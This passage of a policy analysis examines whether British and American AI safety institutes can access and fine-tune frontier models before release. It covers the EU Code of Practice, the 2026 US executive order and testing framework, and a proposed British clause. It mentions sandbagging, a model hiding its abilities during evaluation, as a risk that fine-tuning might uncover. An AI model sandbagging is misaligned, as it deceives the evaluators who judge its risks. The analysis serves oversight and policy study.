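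These events are good evidence that voluntary access can fail quickly and for reasons unrelated to testing. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, since the dispute was over whether UK AISI would get the models at all. But a US-first policy would make fine-tuning harder even if UK AISI always got access before launch. If American testers use most of the time before launch, UK AISI may have only a few days left, and fine-tuning a model takes longer than asking it questions.

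CAISI's access is just as voluntary on paper but probably more secure. Companies want government contracts, and RUSI notes that being a trusted partner of the US government could be very valuable to them commercially. The order of 12 June also showed that Washington can require what it normally asks for. If its own government supported it, CAISI could therefore press for training rights with less fear of losing access.

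### What a British law could have changed

A British law might not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The easiest duty to enforce would require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. According to Anthropic, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so the duty would not have applied. Parliament could try to extend the duty to every model a company develops, wherever it sells them, but Britain would struggle to enforce that against a company whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States.

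A law might have helped more with the models launched on 22 September. If the companies wanted to sell them in Britain, they could have turned down the White House's request more easily by saying that British law required testing. If the White House had issued an order instead, as it did in June, the companies would have had to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

The British government has more power over Google DeepMind than over developers based abroad, because the company is based in London. A British legal right to fine-tune unreleased models would therefore be most reliable with Google DeepMind, which has already promised UK AISI "priority technical access".

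### What the current rules offer

The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule | Legal force | Access before release | Time | Would an institute have a right to fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Whatever is "adequate" for the evaluation | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | No, but an evaluator could argue for it |
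| US executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary for developers | Access to the most capable models, with no stated depth | Up to 30 days | No |
| US testing framework (August 2026) | Voluntary for developers | Secret | Up to 30 days, according to press reports | No, though it might permit fine-tuning |
| British clause (October 2026) | Proposed | Testing of companies' systems | Not reported | Unclear |

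### The EU Code before and after release

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

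*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out different terms for testing a model before and after it goes on sale, and the two are easy to confuse.

Measure 3.5 covers the period after release. Developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The measure doesn't mention fine-tuning or apply to unreleased models. The Code doesn't quite guarantee evaluators a helpful-only model before launch.

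Appendix 3 sets the terms for testing before release. Section 3.2 requires developers to ensure that evaluations bring out what a model can do, using "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that reduce the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by sandbagging. It gives fine-tuning as an example, along with better prompts, tools and more computing power. Evaluations must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant kind of attacker could.

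Section 3.4 requires that the testing team have adequate access for its work, including "as appropriate" activations, gradients, word probabilities, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The team must also have enough time to design, run, debug and analyse the tests. The section gives 20 business days as an example of what would suit most evaluations, not as a fixed entitlement.

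Section 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. They are supposed to carry out evaluations under the whole of Appendix 3, and developers are supposed to give them adequate access for that purpose. An evaluator could therefore argue as follows:

1. The evaluation has to use state-of-the-art methods of elicitation.
2. Fine-tuning is one of the methods listed.
3. For a risk such as sandbagging, other methods may miss what fine-tuning would find.
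4. Access that rules out fine-tuning is therefore inadequate for that risk.

This argument is reasonable, but a developer could answer it in several ways. Fine-tuning is only an example, so other methods might be enough. The list of what testers should receive includes gradients but not the ability to update the model. The developer could also do the fine-tuning itself and let an outside evaluator test the result, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss. And if the relevant attackers could only send prompts to a closed model, the developer might meet the minimum standard without fine-tuning.

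The Code's definitions help the developers too. Best practice, the lowest of its three standards for "appropriate" access, means the methods that developers themselves accept as best. If no developer lets outsiders fine-tune unreleased models, fine-tuning access does not count as best practice, and an evaluator has to rely on the vaguer "state of the art" standard.

Two lesser provisions could help an institute that wanted to fine-tune a model. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and an institute could try to extend this protection to its training examples. Developers must also report to the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and what access outside evaluators had, so the Office could notice if nobody had fine-tuned the model before release.

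### Whether the EU Code reaches the British and American institutes

UK AISI and CAISI could probably qualify as independent evaluators under the Code. It defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions freely. The evaluator must also have suitable expertise and security. The definition doesn't exclude government bodies or require evaluators to be based in the EU.

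But qualifying doesn't entitle an institute to access a model, because the developer chooses its evaluators before release. Anthropic could satisfy the Code by appointing a non-profit instead of UK AISI. If it couldn't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, it could proceed without one, as long as it allowed for the extra uncertainty. It also wouldn't need an outside evaluation if the new model was similar to or safer than one it had already assessed.

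An institute might instead gain access through the AI Office. RUSI notes that Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office request information, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. If it appointed staff from UK AISI, they would be using the AI Office's powers, so they could train a model only if those powers covered training and the AI Office chose to use them for that.

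The EU's experience with Mythos suggests that access can be slow there too. According to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos 5.1 from at least one other European public body. This case doesn't test the Code, because ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

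### The American order and framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the American executive order of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary scheme for early access. It requires officials to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them "to other trusted partners".

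The period of up to 30 days comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say, and the two dates may be far apart. If a developer shares a model with trusted partners in March and the public in May, the government would get access in February or March. The extra time before public release could be very useful for fine-tuning, provided the government kept its access after the 30 days. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order.

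The order doesn't specify which version of a model the government receives, whether its safeguards are on, or whether officials may train it. It rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licensing scheme, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also doesn't guarantee CAISI a role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, while the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, takes part as a consultant.

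The details were supposed to come in a framework that officials had 60 days to design. A White House official announced on 3 August that it was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework's tests assess hacking ability. The framework would therefore be a poor basis for fine-tuning a model to look for hidden knowledge of biology, whatever access it allows.

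The White House decided to share its AI model evaluation framework only with participating companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework mentions fine-tuning. Even if it does, a voluntary framework can set terms for fine-tuning but can't give CAISI a right to do it, because a developer could decline to take part.

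The secrecy affects UK AISI as well. The framework should explain how officials and developers choose the trusted partners that get a model after the US government does. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If they can't be, UK AISI's early access to American models depends on separate decisions by the companies and the White House.

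### Britain's debate about statutory testing

British ministers have moved slowly towards legal powers. In his evidence on 8 July, Narayan defended the voluntary system but said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. His main evidence was that three leading developers were already providing their models early, but less than two months later one of them released Mythos 5.1 without providing it early.

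In October, ministers went further with the clause Smith reported, on inspecting AI companies and testing their systems. It is unclear whether the clause would support fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model changes it, so a developer could argue that a power to test its system doesn't include a power to make and test a different one. The government could reply that training is a recognised way to test for hidden abilities, and cite the EU Code, which lists it as one. Unless the law or later regulations mentioned training, a court might have to decide. eWeek raises a similar problem about AI agents. A testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, login details and internet access.

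A British law could supplement the voluntary agreements. Parliament could require developers to carry out reasonable training requests from UK AISI on their own machines before selling a model in Britain, and to give written reasons if they refused. The two sides could still agree on the data, methods and timetable for each model, which would preserve much of the present system's flexibility. UK AISI could then ask for training without risking its basic access, but it would still depend on goodwill for any model that a developer kept out of the British market.
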